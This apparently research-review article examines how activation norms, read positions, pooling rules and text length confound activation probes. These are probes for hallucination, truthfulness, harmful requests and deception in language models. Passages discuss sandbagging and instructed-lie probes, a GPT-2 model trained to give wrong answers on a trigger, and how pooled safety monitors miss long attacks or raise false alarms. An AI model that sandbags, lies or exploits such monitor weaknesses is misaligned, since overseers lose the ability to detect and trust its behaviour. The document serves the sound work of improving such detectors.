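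Leaving the first token out of the average removes this contribution, but how much difference that makes depends on the model. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a learned gate that scales down the output of attention. The largest token norm in a text averaged about 11,850 without the gate and 146 with it. The more recent Qwen3-Next also has such gates.

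Massive activations can also make a probe score too low. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the next token, and in layers 8 to 28 the probes for the ungated model did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Rescaling each coordinate closed most of the gap to the gated model. Excluding the first token closed the rest, and training longer at a lower learning rate largely did too. The information was present, but the huge coordinates made the probes hard to train.

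### Feature standardization and unit normalization

Kim and colleagues rescaled the coordinates by feature standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean over the dataset and divides by its standard deviation. This puts the coordinates on a common scale, but the examples can still differ in norm. Unit normalization divides each example's vector by its own norm, so that all vectors have length 1. Consider two activations that point in the same direction:

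| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |
| After feature standardization | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| After unit normalization | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

In this dataset, the two texts have activations (3, 4) and (6, 8), with norms 5 and 10. The coordinate means are 4.5 and 6, and the standard deviations are 1.5 and 2. Standardization turns the activations into (-1, -1) and (1, 1), which are as easy to separate as before, whereas unit normalization turns both into (0.6, 0.8).

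Standardizing features cannot remove a confound from a linear probe, because a linear probe on standardized activations is equivalent to one on the raw activations with different weights. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this equivalence to simplify a hallucination detector that averages the activations of an answer's tokens, standardizes each coordinate and applies logistic regression. The paper reduces the last two steps to a single dot product with the averaged activation. Standardization can still change which weights training finds, because without it a penalty on large weights favors coordinates with large values.

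Unit normalization removes the norm but not position, because position also affects an activation's direction. Suppose the second coordinate encodes position, and the activations are (10, 1) at token 20 and (10, 2) at token 26. After unit normalization, they are about (0.995, 0.100) and (0.981, 0.196), and a probe can still distinguish them by the second coordinate. In GPT-2, the positional part of an activation is large and follows a spiral, and unit normalization would leave most of this pattern intact. The first token also remains recognizable by its direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and keep a stable direction afterwards.

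Unit normalization can make length easier to detect if researchers apply it after mean pooling. In the example with independent noise, the pooled vector's component along μ averages 10 at both lengths. Dividing by the norm makes it about 10/13.8 = 0.73 for 10 tokens and 10/10.4 = 0.96 for 100 tokens. A linear probe that could not use the difference in norm can use this difference in direction. Normalizing each token's vector before averaging avoids the problem in this example, because the expected average is then the same at every length.

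### Probes with and without the norm

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether norms carry the label in four datasets commonly used to study truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments). For each of their seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, they trained one linear probe on raw activations, one on unit-normalized activations and one on the norm alone. The ranges of accuracy across the models were:

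| Dataset | Raw activation | Unit-normalized | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 57.6–86.0% | 58.4–85.5% | 50.5–57.9% |
| SST-2 | 71.6–92.8% | 71.0–93.0% | 45.2–53.4% |
| CivilComments | 65.9–84.0% | 65.0–84.5% | 46.6–56.8% |
| IMDB | 75.4–91.2% | 74.5–91.0% | 47.9–55.1% |

Unit normalization never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. The norm-only probes averaged 52% over the 28 combinations of model and dataset, close to chance. Gemma's norms vary widely, but the norm-only probes still reached only 47% to 52% there, so a highly variable norm need not be related to the label.

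On TruthfulQA, the norm-only probe scored above 50% for all seven models and averaged 54%, so norm and label may be weakly related in that dataset. That relationship can't explain much of the raw probes' performance, because they did equally well after unit normalization.

These results are good evidence that probes for these properties don't need the norm. They do not rule out length or position as confounds, because information about both can remain after unit normalization. Aparin and Gaintseva do not report which tokens' activations the probes use, so it is unclear whether the results apply to mean-pooled activations. A linear probe on the norm alone would miss a class whose norms were unusually small in some texts and unusually large in others.

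The norm does affect what the models write. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a concept, lengthening the altered vectors by 20% reduced the model's perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the concept changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

### When the norm is a threat

The norm is unlikely to confound a linear probe that reads one layer at a fixed position after the first few tokens, if the texts in both classes have the same format. It is a more serious concern when the classes differ in length and the probe averages over all tokens, including the first, or when positive and negative examples come from different positions, layers or models. For instance, if the positive examples came from a fine-tuned model with activations 10% smaller than those of the original, the norm could indicate which model produced each example.

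How well the norm predicts the label depends on the difference between the classes relative to the spread within them, so the norm's overall variation is a poor guide. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the norm at the last prompt token has a standard deviation of about 8% of its mean. If that were the spread within each class, class means only 8% apart would give an AUROC of 0.76, as did the gap between 20 and 26 tokens in the earlier example.

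To measure how well the activation norm predicts the label, a researcher can train a classifier on the norm alone, using the same read position, pooling method and data split as the probe. If this classifier performs well, the researcher can then retrain the probe on unit-normalized activations. A large drop in the probe's score would suggest that the original probe relied on the norm. That reliance is not necessarily a mistake, since the property of interest may itself change the norm. For example, if harmful requests produced larger activations than harmless ones even at equal length, position and format, the norm could be a legitimate part of the signal.

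## How does the choice of tokens bring length into a probe's score?

Whether a probe reads a single token or pools several affects which properties it can detect and how the text's length influences its score.

### Moving the read position by a few tokens

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, researchers trained probes on Qwen3-4B to distinguish short-term choices, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting", from long-term ones, such as "Culture-building and capability development". Each text was a question followed by one of the two choices. The researchers first read activations at the final newline, which the chat template adds to every prompt. Switching to the last token of the choice raised accuracy at the best layer from about 93% to 99.2%. It also raised the norm of the steering vector, which is the difference between the mean activations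 of the two classes, from 2.62 to 30.30.

A probe reached 93% at the newline, so the newline must have contained much of the relevant information. The study nevertheless describes the earlier vector as essentially noise, because the newline carries only what attention has moved there. The larger norm is weak evidence of a clearer signal, because vectors at the same token probably differ less both between the classes and within them.

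Length alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The newline always comes five tokens after the last token of the choice, so ordering the texts by position gives the same ranking at both tokens, although one token may encode position more clearly than the other. A more plausible explanation is the word at the position the probe reads. The last token of the choice varies from text to text, and probes there already reached about 80% at layer 0, where activations still mostly reflect individual words. However, words can't explain the whole result, because the best probe also scored above 95% on a second dataset with different vocabulary.

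The gain is also small in absolute terms. On the 120 test texts, 99.2% accuracy means one error and 93% means about eight. The reported accuracy is the highest among 36 layers.

Template tokens are sometimes the better choice. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared several read positions and chose the final newline for Qwen-3.5-122B and the token that closes the user's turn for Gemma-3-27B. On Gemma, probes that used the mean over the task's own tokens did visibly worse. Probes from different positions pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests they measured the same property with different precision. The text before the read position also matters. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), appending a fixed classification prompt to the input improved probes for malicious requests, whether they read one token or pooled many.

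### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Changing the read position can also change which property the probe measures. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template that follows it, in three chat models. At each position, the researchers computed one mean activation for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which mean was more similar to the activations for harmful instructions that the model accepted and for harmless ones that it refused.

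Activations grouped mainly by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last template token. When the model had accepted a harmful instruction, its activations mostly resembled those for other harmful instructions at the first position, but those for accepted harmless instructions at the second. Refused harmless instructions showed the opposite pattern. Without the template tokens, the refusal rate for harmful instructions fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

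An instruction has the same length at both positions, so length alone cannot easily explain why the instruction changes groups. Length could still contribute, because the groups came from different datasets. An intervention by Zhao and colleagues provides better evidence that the two directions differ. They asked Qwen2 whether harmless instructions could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations shifted its answers from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

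Refusal is a confound when a researcher trains a harmfulness probe at the last template token using only refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. In that case, refusal matches the label perfectly and the activations encode it. Matching the requests for length would not remove this confound.

### How pooling can turn length into a shortcut

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines several common pooling rules. Mean pooling averages the token scores, and maximum pooling takes the highest. The maximum of rolling means averages the scores within a fixed-width sliding window and takes the highest average.

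Pooling doesn't remove positional information. Suppose each token's score contains a term c·t, where t is the token's position and c is positive. Ignoring everything else, a text of n tokens scores c·n when the probe reads the last token or takes the maximum, and c(n + 1)/2 when it takes the mean. Texts of 20 and 26 tokens have mean scores of 10.5c and 13.5c, so the longer text still ranks higher.

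Maximum pooling can favour longer texts even when the token scores contain no positional information. Suppose that all scores are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. If a positive text has n₁ tokens and a negative one has n₂, the highest of the n₁ + n₂ scores is equally likely to belong to any token. The positive text therefore wins with probability

AUROC = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

If a probe takes the maximum of its token scores, and those scores are independent noise from the same distribution, a text of n tokens scores higher than a text of m tokens with probability n/(n + m). This probability is 0.57 for 26 against 20 tokens, 0.67 for 200 against 100, and 0.99 for 10,000 against 100. A probe with random weights could separate longer texts from shorter ones this well. With normally distributed noise, mean pooling would give 0.5, unless the mean includes the first token's unusually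 large vector.

### Longer texts at deployment

In these examples, length differs between the classes and raises the probe's score, so it acts as a shortcut. A different problem arises if the training texts in both classes are short but the probe is deployed on long ones. The pooled scores then change, even though length may be unrelated to the label in both settings. A length-only baseline on the training data can detect the shortcut but not this shift.

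With maximum pooling, the main risk is false alarms. If the score of each harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, the probe flags a harmless text of n tokens with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Mean pooling can miss a short harmful passage in a long text, because the passage has little effect on the average. If 20 tokens score +5 and all others score zero, the average is 1.0 in a text of 100 tokens but 0.01 in one of 10,000. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag only the shorter text.

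A lower threshold for long texts would help only partly. If every token score also contains independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, the signal in the mean shrinks as 1/n but the noise only as 1/√n. The table shows the results for p = 1 in 10,000. The AUROC compares harmful and harmless texts of the same length.

| Text length in tokens | Maximum pooling: harmless texts flagged | Mean pooling: average with 20 tokens at +5 | Mean pooling: AUROC |
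|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 900,000 | nearly 100% | 0.0001 | 0.53 |

Correlation between token scores reduces false alarms. If scores were identical within runs of ten tokens, a 10,000-token text would contain only 1,000 independent scores, and the probe would flag 9.5% of such texts instead of 63%. Correlated noise would also make mean pooling less accurate than it is in the table.

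A rolling window is a compromise between the two rules. If the 20 harmful tokens are adjacent, a ten-token window fits inside them, and its average score is 5 before noise, regardless of text length. A single high score among harmless tokens counts a tenth as much as it would under maximum pooling. But a window would also dilute harmful evidence confined to one token.

### Attention probes

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It computes a second score for each token, converts these scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the token values. A probe with several heads does this once per head and adds the results.

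Learned weights reduce dilution but do not eliminate it. Suppose the 20 relevant tokens each have an attention score of 5 and a value of +5, while both are zero for every other token. Each relevant token then gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of an irrelevant one. The probe's output is about 4.9 for a sequence of 100 tokens, 1.1 for 10,000 and 0.02 for 900,000.

EleutherAI's version of the attention probe also learns a position weight for each head. It multiplies this weight by the token's index and adds the product to the attention score. A large positive weight makes the head attend almost entirely to the last token, and a negative weight favours early tokens. The probe can therefore select tokens by position, regardless of their content. Without this term, it could still use the positional information in the activations.

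In EleutherAI's tests on two Gemma models, mean-pooled probes did better than last-token probes on one group of datasets and worse on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean-pooled probes, but on the second group they were not clearly better than last-token probes. EleutherAI concluded that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever simpler method works better on a given dataset.

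### The Gemini study

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several pooling rules on much longer texts. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They then tested the probes on long prompts that combined a request with entire code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request before, after or within the code.

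Neither the training prompts nor the validation prompts used to set the thresholds included these long texts. The study therefore tests the effect of a change in text length at deployment, although the added code also changes the content.

Their MultiMax probe first passes each token's activation through a small neural network. Each head then takes the highest score among all tokens, and the probe adds these maxima. They also tested a rolling probe, which computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. The exponential-average probe uses a linear probe trained with mean pooling, but at test time it smooths the token scores and takes the maximum. The error rates were:

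| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short harmless prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of exponential average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
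| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The two linear probes provide the clearest comparison, because both use mean pooling in training. Changing the pooling rule at test time reduced missed long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%, but false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. Both changes match the calculations above. (The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the team selected the random seed and threshold separately for each method.)

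The attention probe also missed most long attacks, as we would expect from dilution. The paper says softmax weighting causes too many false alarms on long inputs, but its results show none for this probe. These error rates depend on a threshold chosen for short prompts, so they don't measure how well the mean-pooled and attention probes ranked long attacks above long harmless prompts.

MultiMax caught nearly all long attacks and raised false alarms on 7.76% of the long harmless prompts. If tokens were independent, that rate would mean about one false alarm per 11 million tokens. But a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of the same harmless prompts, and results for probes that used MultiMax at test time varied widely between random seeds. The team chose the rolling probe for further experiments.

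Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem, at 22 times the training cost. Attention probes can therefore learn to handle long texts, but not from short training examples. On public datasets with no distribution shift between training and testing, attention probes had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression.

### No pooling rule is best everywhere

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studied hallucination detection in answers limited to 256 or 1,024 tokens. Maximum pooling had the highest mean score in all six combinations of model and length limit. On one model, Mistral-Nemo, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 points at the shorter limit to 12.1 at the longer one. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the prompts and the proportion of hallucinated answers also differed between the two settings.

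By contrast, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that reading the last token separated the truthfulness and sentiment classes better than maximum pooling did in all three models they tested. They computed the probe directions from last-token activations, which may have put maximum pooling at a disadvantage.

The amount of training data can also change the ranking. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) compared last-token probes with probes that smooth the scores of all tokens and take the maximum. The last-token probes needed fewer labels to approach their best performance, but with many labels the pooled probes overtook them on Qwen2.5 models. The paired texts in the datasets differed only in the words that determined the label, so length differences were probably small and unlikely to explain the pooled probes' advantage.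 Pooling may not explain it either, because those probes also read every layer.

### When the pooling rule reverses an effect

A small experiment in 2026 shows how strongly the choice of pooled tokens can affect a deception probe. The experimenter trained probes on 287 role-playing responses and tested them on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, some of which were sandbagging (deliberately poor performance). One probe averaged activations over the whole response, and the other averaged them over its last four tokens. The experimenter then replaced each test response with a fixed sentence stating only the selected answer, and kept the original label.

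| Tokens averaged | Original response, AUROC | Fixed sentence, AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same replacement raised one AUROC and lowered the other, and the two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The experimenter had chosen this measure and the four-token window using other models, and fixed both before analysing the test model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the result is less likely to come from trying many comparisons. After a correction to how the code assembled the training responses, the difference was 0.395.

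The fixed sentence made the responses nearly equal in length but also removed the reasoning on which the sandbagging labels were based, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect was due to length. Both probes scored below 0.5 with the fixed sentence, which means neither pooling rule produced a useful detector. The final test used only one model, and in an earlier trial on Gemma-2-9B, the replacement barely changed the whole-response probe's score.

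The dataset each question came from was another possible confound, since ranking the responses by it alone gave an AUROC of 0.946. The two pooling rules also had opposite effects within each dataset, but one dataset had only 21 deceptive responses and another only 29 honest ones.

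## Do truth, hallucination and deception probes read text length?

Language models often write longer answers when they get the facts wrong, so length can predict hallucination (fluent output that is false or unsupported) without access to activations. How much of a detector's performance comes from length varies widely between studies and depends heavily on where the labels and texts come from.

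### Wrong answers tend to be longer

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared hallucination detectors on three factual question sets, NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, each with roughly 3,600 to 4,200 questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a main answer to each question with little randomness in word choice, and ten more answers with greater randomness. GPT-4o-mini labelled the main answer correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations. By these labels, hallucinated answers were longer than correct ones and varied more in length.

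The researchers then treated length itself as a detector. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three collections, with five example answers in the prompt:

| Detector | Source of the score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalized entropy | token probabilities of several answers | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | disagreement in meaning between answers | 0.773 | 0.732 |
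| EigenScore | activations of several answers | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | activations | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | length | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of several answers | length | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of those lengths | length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Only EigenScore and effective rank use activations, and both are fixed formulas for how widely the activations spread over different directions, not trained probes. The length of a single answer scored within 0.01 of effective rank on both models. The best detector on each model still beat the best length statistic, but by only 0.02 to 0.03.

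Calculating the standard deviation of answer lengths requires several answers to the same question. It partly measures whether the model keeps changing its answer, which is a sign of uncertainty and not just a confound. A probe that reads one answer has access only to that answer's length, which scored 0.671 and 0.693. Refusals may account for some of that performance, since declining to answer usually takes a full sentence and a correct answer may take two words.

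EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and effective rank at 0.76 and 0.80. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that such methods may mainly detect variation in length. The correlations are compatible with that but don't establish it. If uncertainty makes a model both write more and produce more scattered activations, length and these scores will correlate even when each responds to uncertainty separately. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing correct and incorrect answers of the same length.

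### Labels that depend on length

Length can also get into the labels. Many earlier evaluations labelled answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. It takes the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, and combines precision (its share of the answer) with recall (its share of the reference):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

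A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its F1 score against the reference is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Neil Armstrong" and the model writes "The first person to walk on the Moon was astronaut Neil Armstrong". Recall is 1, but precision is only 2/12, so F1 is 0.29 and the rule labels a correct answer a hallucination. Without the word "astronaut", F1 would be 0.31 and the answer would pass.

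ROUGE labels favour any detector that responds to length. For Mistral on NQ-Open, without example answers in the prompt, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.873 against ROUGE labels but 0.669 against GPT-4o-mini labels, and effective rank had 0.925 and 0.678. Duplicating sentences in the answers, which adds no information, raised AUROC against ROUGE labels on the same questions from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

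GPT-4o-mini's labels are not perfect either. In a sample of 200 answers, their agreement with human annotators was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so neither figure describes ordinary answers. Labels that depend on length are a bigger problem for a trained probe than for a fixed formula, because the probe can fit them by learning to detect length.

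### A probe that still works at equal length

*Grounding Probes*, the study whose hallucination detector averages activations over an answer's tokens, made the comparison at equal length. Its probe uses activations from an observer, a separate language model that processes the source documents, the question and the finished response without generating text. The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, in which human annotators marked every passage that the source documents did not support. The test set had 2,700 responses from six models, and 34.9% of the responses contained an unsupported passage.

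With Qwen2.5 14B as the observer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.664 for length alone. When the researchers sorted the responses into ten equal groups by length and compared hallucinated and faithful responses only within each group, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.881.

The results by task also suggest that length plays a small part:

| Task | Length alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
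| Question answering | 0.712 | 0.858 |
| Summarization | 0.515 | 0.838 |
| Turning structured data into text | 0.482 | 0.880 |
| All tasks together | 0.664 | 0.894 |

The probe did best on the task where length was useless for predicting hallucination. Length predicted hallucination much better across all tasks together than within the three tasks separately, where its scores averaged 0.570. This is probably because the tasks differ in both typical length and hallucination rate, which ranged from 17.8% to 64.3%, so longer responses look riskier partly because they come from tasks with more hallucination.

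Differences between tasks also raised the probe's score. When scored separately on each task, it averaged 0.859, 0.035 below its score on all tasks together. Mixing the tasks therefore raised its score by more than length did in the comparison above. When scored separately on each of the six models that wrote the responses, it averaged 0.857. The mammography model in the first section gained in the same way when its test set mixed two countries.

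### Why a predictive confound can explain so little

The fall is only 0.013, even though length alone scores 0.164 above chance and the probe 0.394 above chance. AUROC gains aren't additive, so the ratio of these two gains doesn't mean that length accounts for about 40% of the probe's performance.

Suppose that a probe combines length with one other signal. Both follow normal distributions with equal spread in the two classes, they are independent within each class, and the probe weights them optimally. Let z be the value at which the standard normal distribution function Φ equals the AUROC. Then

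z(probe)² = z(length)² + z(other)²

AUROCs of 0.894 and 0.664 correspond to z values of 1.248 and 0.423, whose squares are 1.558 and 0.179. Subtracting the second square from the first leaves 1.379 for the other signal, which gives it a z of 1.174 and an AUROC of about 0.880. A weak signal contributes little beside a strong one because their strengths add as squares.

This is also the score that such a probe would get among responses of equal length, and it almost exactly matches the 0.881 in *Grounding Probes*. The real distributions are surely less tidy, but the match means that the small drop doesn't rule out the probe using length, because a probe that took full advantage of length would lose only about 0.014. The drop does show that the probe has a strong signal without length.

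If hallucinated and faithful responses were equally long on average, this hypothetical probe's AUROC would fall to about 0.865 without retraining, still a modest loss.

Length alone reached an AUROC of 0.712 on question answering, so the same formula allows a larger effect there. A probe with an AUROC of 0.858 that made full use of length would fall to about 0.82 among responses of equal length. The ten length groups mixed all three tasks, so the drop for question answering could be larger than the average of 0.013. Responses within a group also differ somewhat in length, which could make the measured drop too small.

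### Benchmarks that length can solve

Length is a much stronger shortcut in some benchmarks that come with ready-made answers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tested detectors that choose the correct answer from several candidates. Before settling on its benchmarks, the study measured how often the correct answer was the shortest. Picking the shorter of two candidates was right for 88.8% of TriviaQA items and 95.9% of HaluEval items, compared with 50% by chance. The correct answers were shorter by an average of 3.3 tokens in TriviaQA and 11.6 in HaluEval, and the study excluded both benchmarks.

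*The Illusion of Progress* also uses TriviaQA, but there the length of a single answer had an AUROC of only 0.640 for Llama and 0.729 for Mistral. These figures are roughly comparable to the accuracy of the shortest-answer rule, which is a kind of AUROC within questions when each question has two candidates. The questions come from the same source, but models wrote the answers freely in *The Illusion of Progress*, while the other study compared fixed candidates. The result of a length check therefore applies to the particular set of answers tested, not to the whole benchmark.

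The 12 benchmarks that the study kept can still contain length cues, even though the shortest-answer rule did worse than chance on them. In the Story Cloze test, which offers two endings to a short story, the rule was right 39.3% of the time, so always choosing the longer ending would be right 60.7% of the time if the two endings were never equally long.

Ties in length can also distort the score. In FACTOR, the wrong answers change one fact in the correct text, so many candidates probably have the same length. If ties count as errors, the rule can score far below chance even when the correct answer is not longer. It scored 1.4% to 5.1% on FACTOR, where chance is 25%. A fair check would split the credit for ties and also test the opposite rule.

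HaluEval's correct and incorrect answers also differ in style, because people wrote the correct ones and a language model wrote the incorrect ones. A classifier given only the set of words in each answer, and no activations, separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.966. Matching the answers for length would not remove this difference.

The length shortcut also weakens one piece of evidence from *Grounding Probes*. Its probes, which were not trained on HaluEval, scored 0.837 to 0.943 on that benchmark's question-answering part but only 0.643 to 0.804 on summarization and dialogue. The probes may still be relying on length in question answering, because hallucinated answers may be longer in both the training data and HaluEval.

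### What PARALLAX adds

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked more broadly for artifacts of benchmark construction, using 22 detection methods and six collections of texts. In four of them, including HaluEval, the prompt contains answer text. A baseline that measures similarity in wording, without using activations, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal collection and about 0.7 on the other two of these four.

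They also introduced a probe called DRIFT, which averages the activations of the response tokens at each of four layers, takes the differences between layers, and applies logistic regression. Its inputs include the norms of those differences, which could encode text length because averages over fewer tokens tend to have larger norms. The norms were evidently not essential, since DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval with them and 0.95 without them.

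When the language model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC dropped to 0.62, so most of its original score depended on how HaluEval supplies the answers. Length, style and specific words all changed together, so the experiment does not show which was responsible. On HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat as freely generated, DRIFT and SAPLMA, a simpler probe that reads the last token, both scored 0.91. The wording baseline scored 0.77.

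Some of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's other conclusions need caution. They state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table ranges from 0.39 to 0.78. *Grounding Probes* reports higher scores on RAGTruth, from 0.879 to 0.894. One possible reason for the gap is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's small training set. They used 500 RAGTruth responses, 400 of them for training, while DRIFT has 49,164 input features on their main model. Near-chance results in one experiment don't mean that activations lack information about hallucination.

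### Lies and longer prompts

Deception studies have a different length problem, because the instruction to lie usually makes the prompt longer. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) measured how activations differ between honest answers and instructed lies. The lying prompts set up a fictional story in which the correct answer is wrong and instructed the model to stay in character, while the honest prompts contained only the question.

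The main measure is not a trained probe. For each layer, Nyoma places the tokens' activation vectors in a matrix H with one row per token, and computes its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which describe how far the rows extend along successive perpendicular directions. The residual rank is the share that remains outside the eight largest:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The score for a text is the mean over layers. This score depends on length by construction. A text of eight tokens or fewer always scores zero, because its matrix has at most eight nonzero singular values. If all singular values were equal, a text of n tokens would score 1 − 8/n, which is 0.81 for 43 tokens and 0.89 for 73. Real activations score much lower because a few directions dominate, but longer texts can still span more directions.

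To test whether length explained the difference, Nyoma added repeated "Note:" tokens to the front of the honest prompts until they were as long as the lie prompts. The test used 20 geographical facts and one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

| | Honest | Lie | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.160 | 0.238 | 1.489 | 1.000 |
| Honest prompts padded | 0.179 | 0.238 | 1.326 | 1.000 |

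Padding lowered the ratio from 1.489 to 1.326, reducing its excess over 1 by about a third, and shrank the absolute gap by about a quarter. Every lie still scored higher than every honest answer, and Nyoma concludes that "the gap is about deception, not length".

The experiment does not support the claim "not length", because padding narrowed the gap, which means length contributed to it. AUROC did not reflect this because it was at its maximum, where it stays until the two distributions overlap. Testing only 20 facts also leaves some uncertainty, since a method that orders just 86% of such pairs correctly would have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

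The filler may also have made the correction too weak. Repeating one phrase adds many rows to the matrix, but these rows are probably similar, so they add few new directions. Ordinary sentences of the same length might have raised the honest score further. The filler also removed the difference in length without making the prompts comparable in content, since only the honest prompts contained filler and only the lie prompts contained a role-play instruction. The sandbagging experiment with fixed sentences had a similar weakness, because it removed the model's reasoning along with the extra length.

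Another experiment shows that filler can itself have large effects. Nyoma trained linear probes for lies on one model and tested them on another, after describing each activation by its similarity to a shared set of 48 neutral prompts. After padding, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 still had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. An AUROC near 0 means the probe still separated the classes but in reverse order, so the filler did more than remove a signal. Nyoma treats the Phi-3 result as unresolved because it could reflect length or an unusual sensitivity to the filler.

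A probe trained on English lies still scored 1.000 at detecting lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German when the honest prompts were padded from about 43 to 73 tokens, so it does not need total length as a cue. It may instead be detecting the role-play instruction, which every lie prompt in the test had. However, probes trained on role-play lies partly transferred to a bluffing game with different instructions, with a mean AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family, so they cannot depend only on the exact wording.

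Nyoma also trained GPT-2 models to give wrong answers whenever a trigger appeared in the question, and compared them with models trained to give the same wrong answers without a trigger. Residual rank was more than twice as high in the models with the trigger. This design controls for whether the answer is wrong, but the trigger lengthens the prompt, which can raise residual rank substantially when questions are short. If all singular values were equal, going from 12 to 15 tokens would raise it from 0.33 to 0.47. Nyoma reports the padding test for Qwen2.5-1.5B but not for GPT-2, so it is unclear how much of the GPT-2 difference comes from the trigger's length.

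### Short true and false statements

True and false statements built from a template can differ much less in length. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses sentences such as "The city of Boston is in the United States", taken from the datasets of Marks and Tegmark. For a given city, the true and false versions differ only in the country, so their lengths can differ only if the two country names have different numbers of tokens.

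Suppose that 80% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones end in a one-token country name, and the rest end in a two-token name. Ranking the shorter statements as true would then give an AUROC of only 0.60, because so many pairs are tied. Linear probes on these statements score close to 1 from the early or middle layers onwards. Length could contribute a little to that score, but it can't produce it unless name lengths differ far more sharply between the classes.

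A probe can still fail to measure truth in these datasets. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on the affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Boston is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues attribute the reversed ranking in the early layers to polarity, meaning whether a sentence contains a negation.

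A length cue in the country names would also reverse under negation, because the true sentences would contain the wrong countries. But in the example above, the AUROC would only move from 0.60 to 0.40, whereas the probes went from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The size of the reversal suggests that the probes read something other than length, perhaps whether the city and the country belong together.

There is little direct evidence on length for this kind of data. Poulis and colleagues deliberately varied the layer, the task and the instruction, but not length. Anyone with the dataset and the model's tokenizer could compute a length-only baseline without running the model. This baseline would be most useful for datasets with freely written statements, where a false claim may come with extra detail, and for the longer templates that list several cities.

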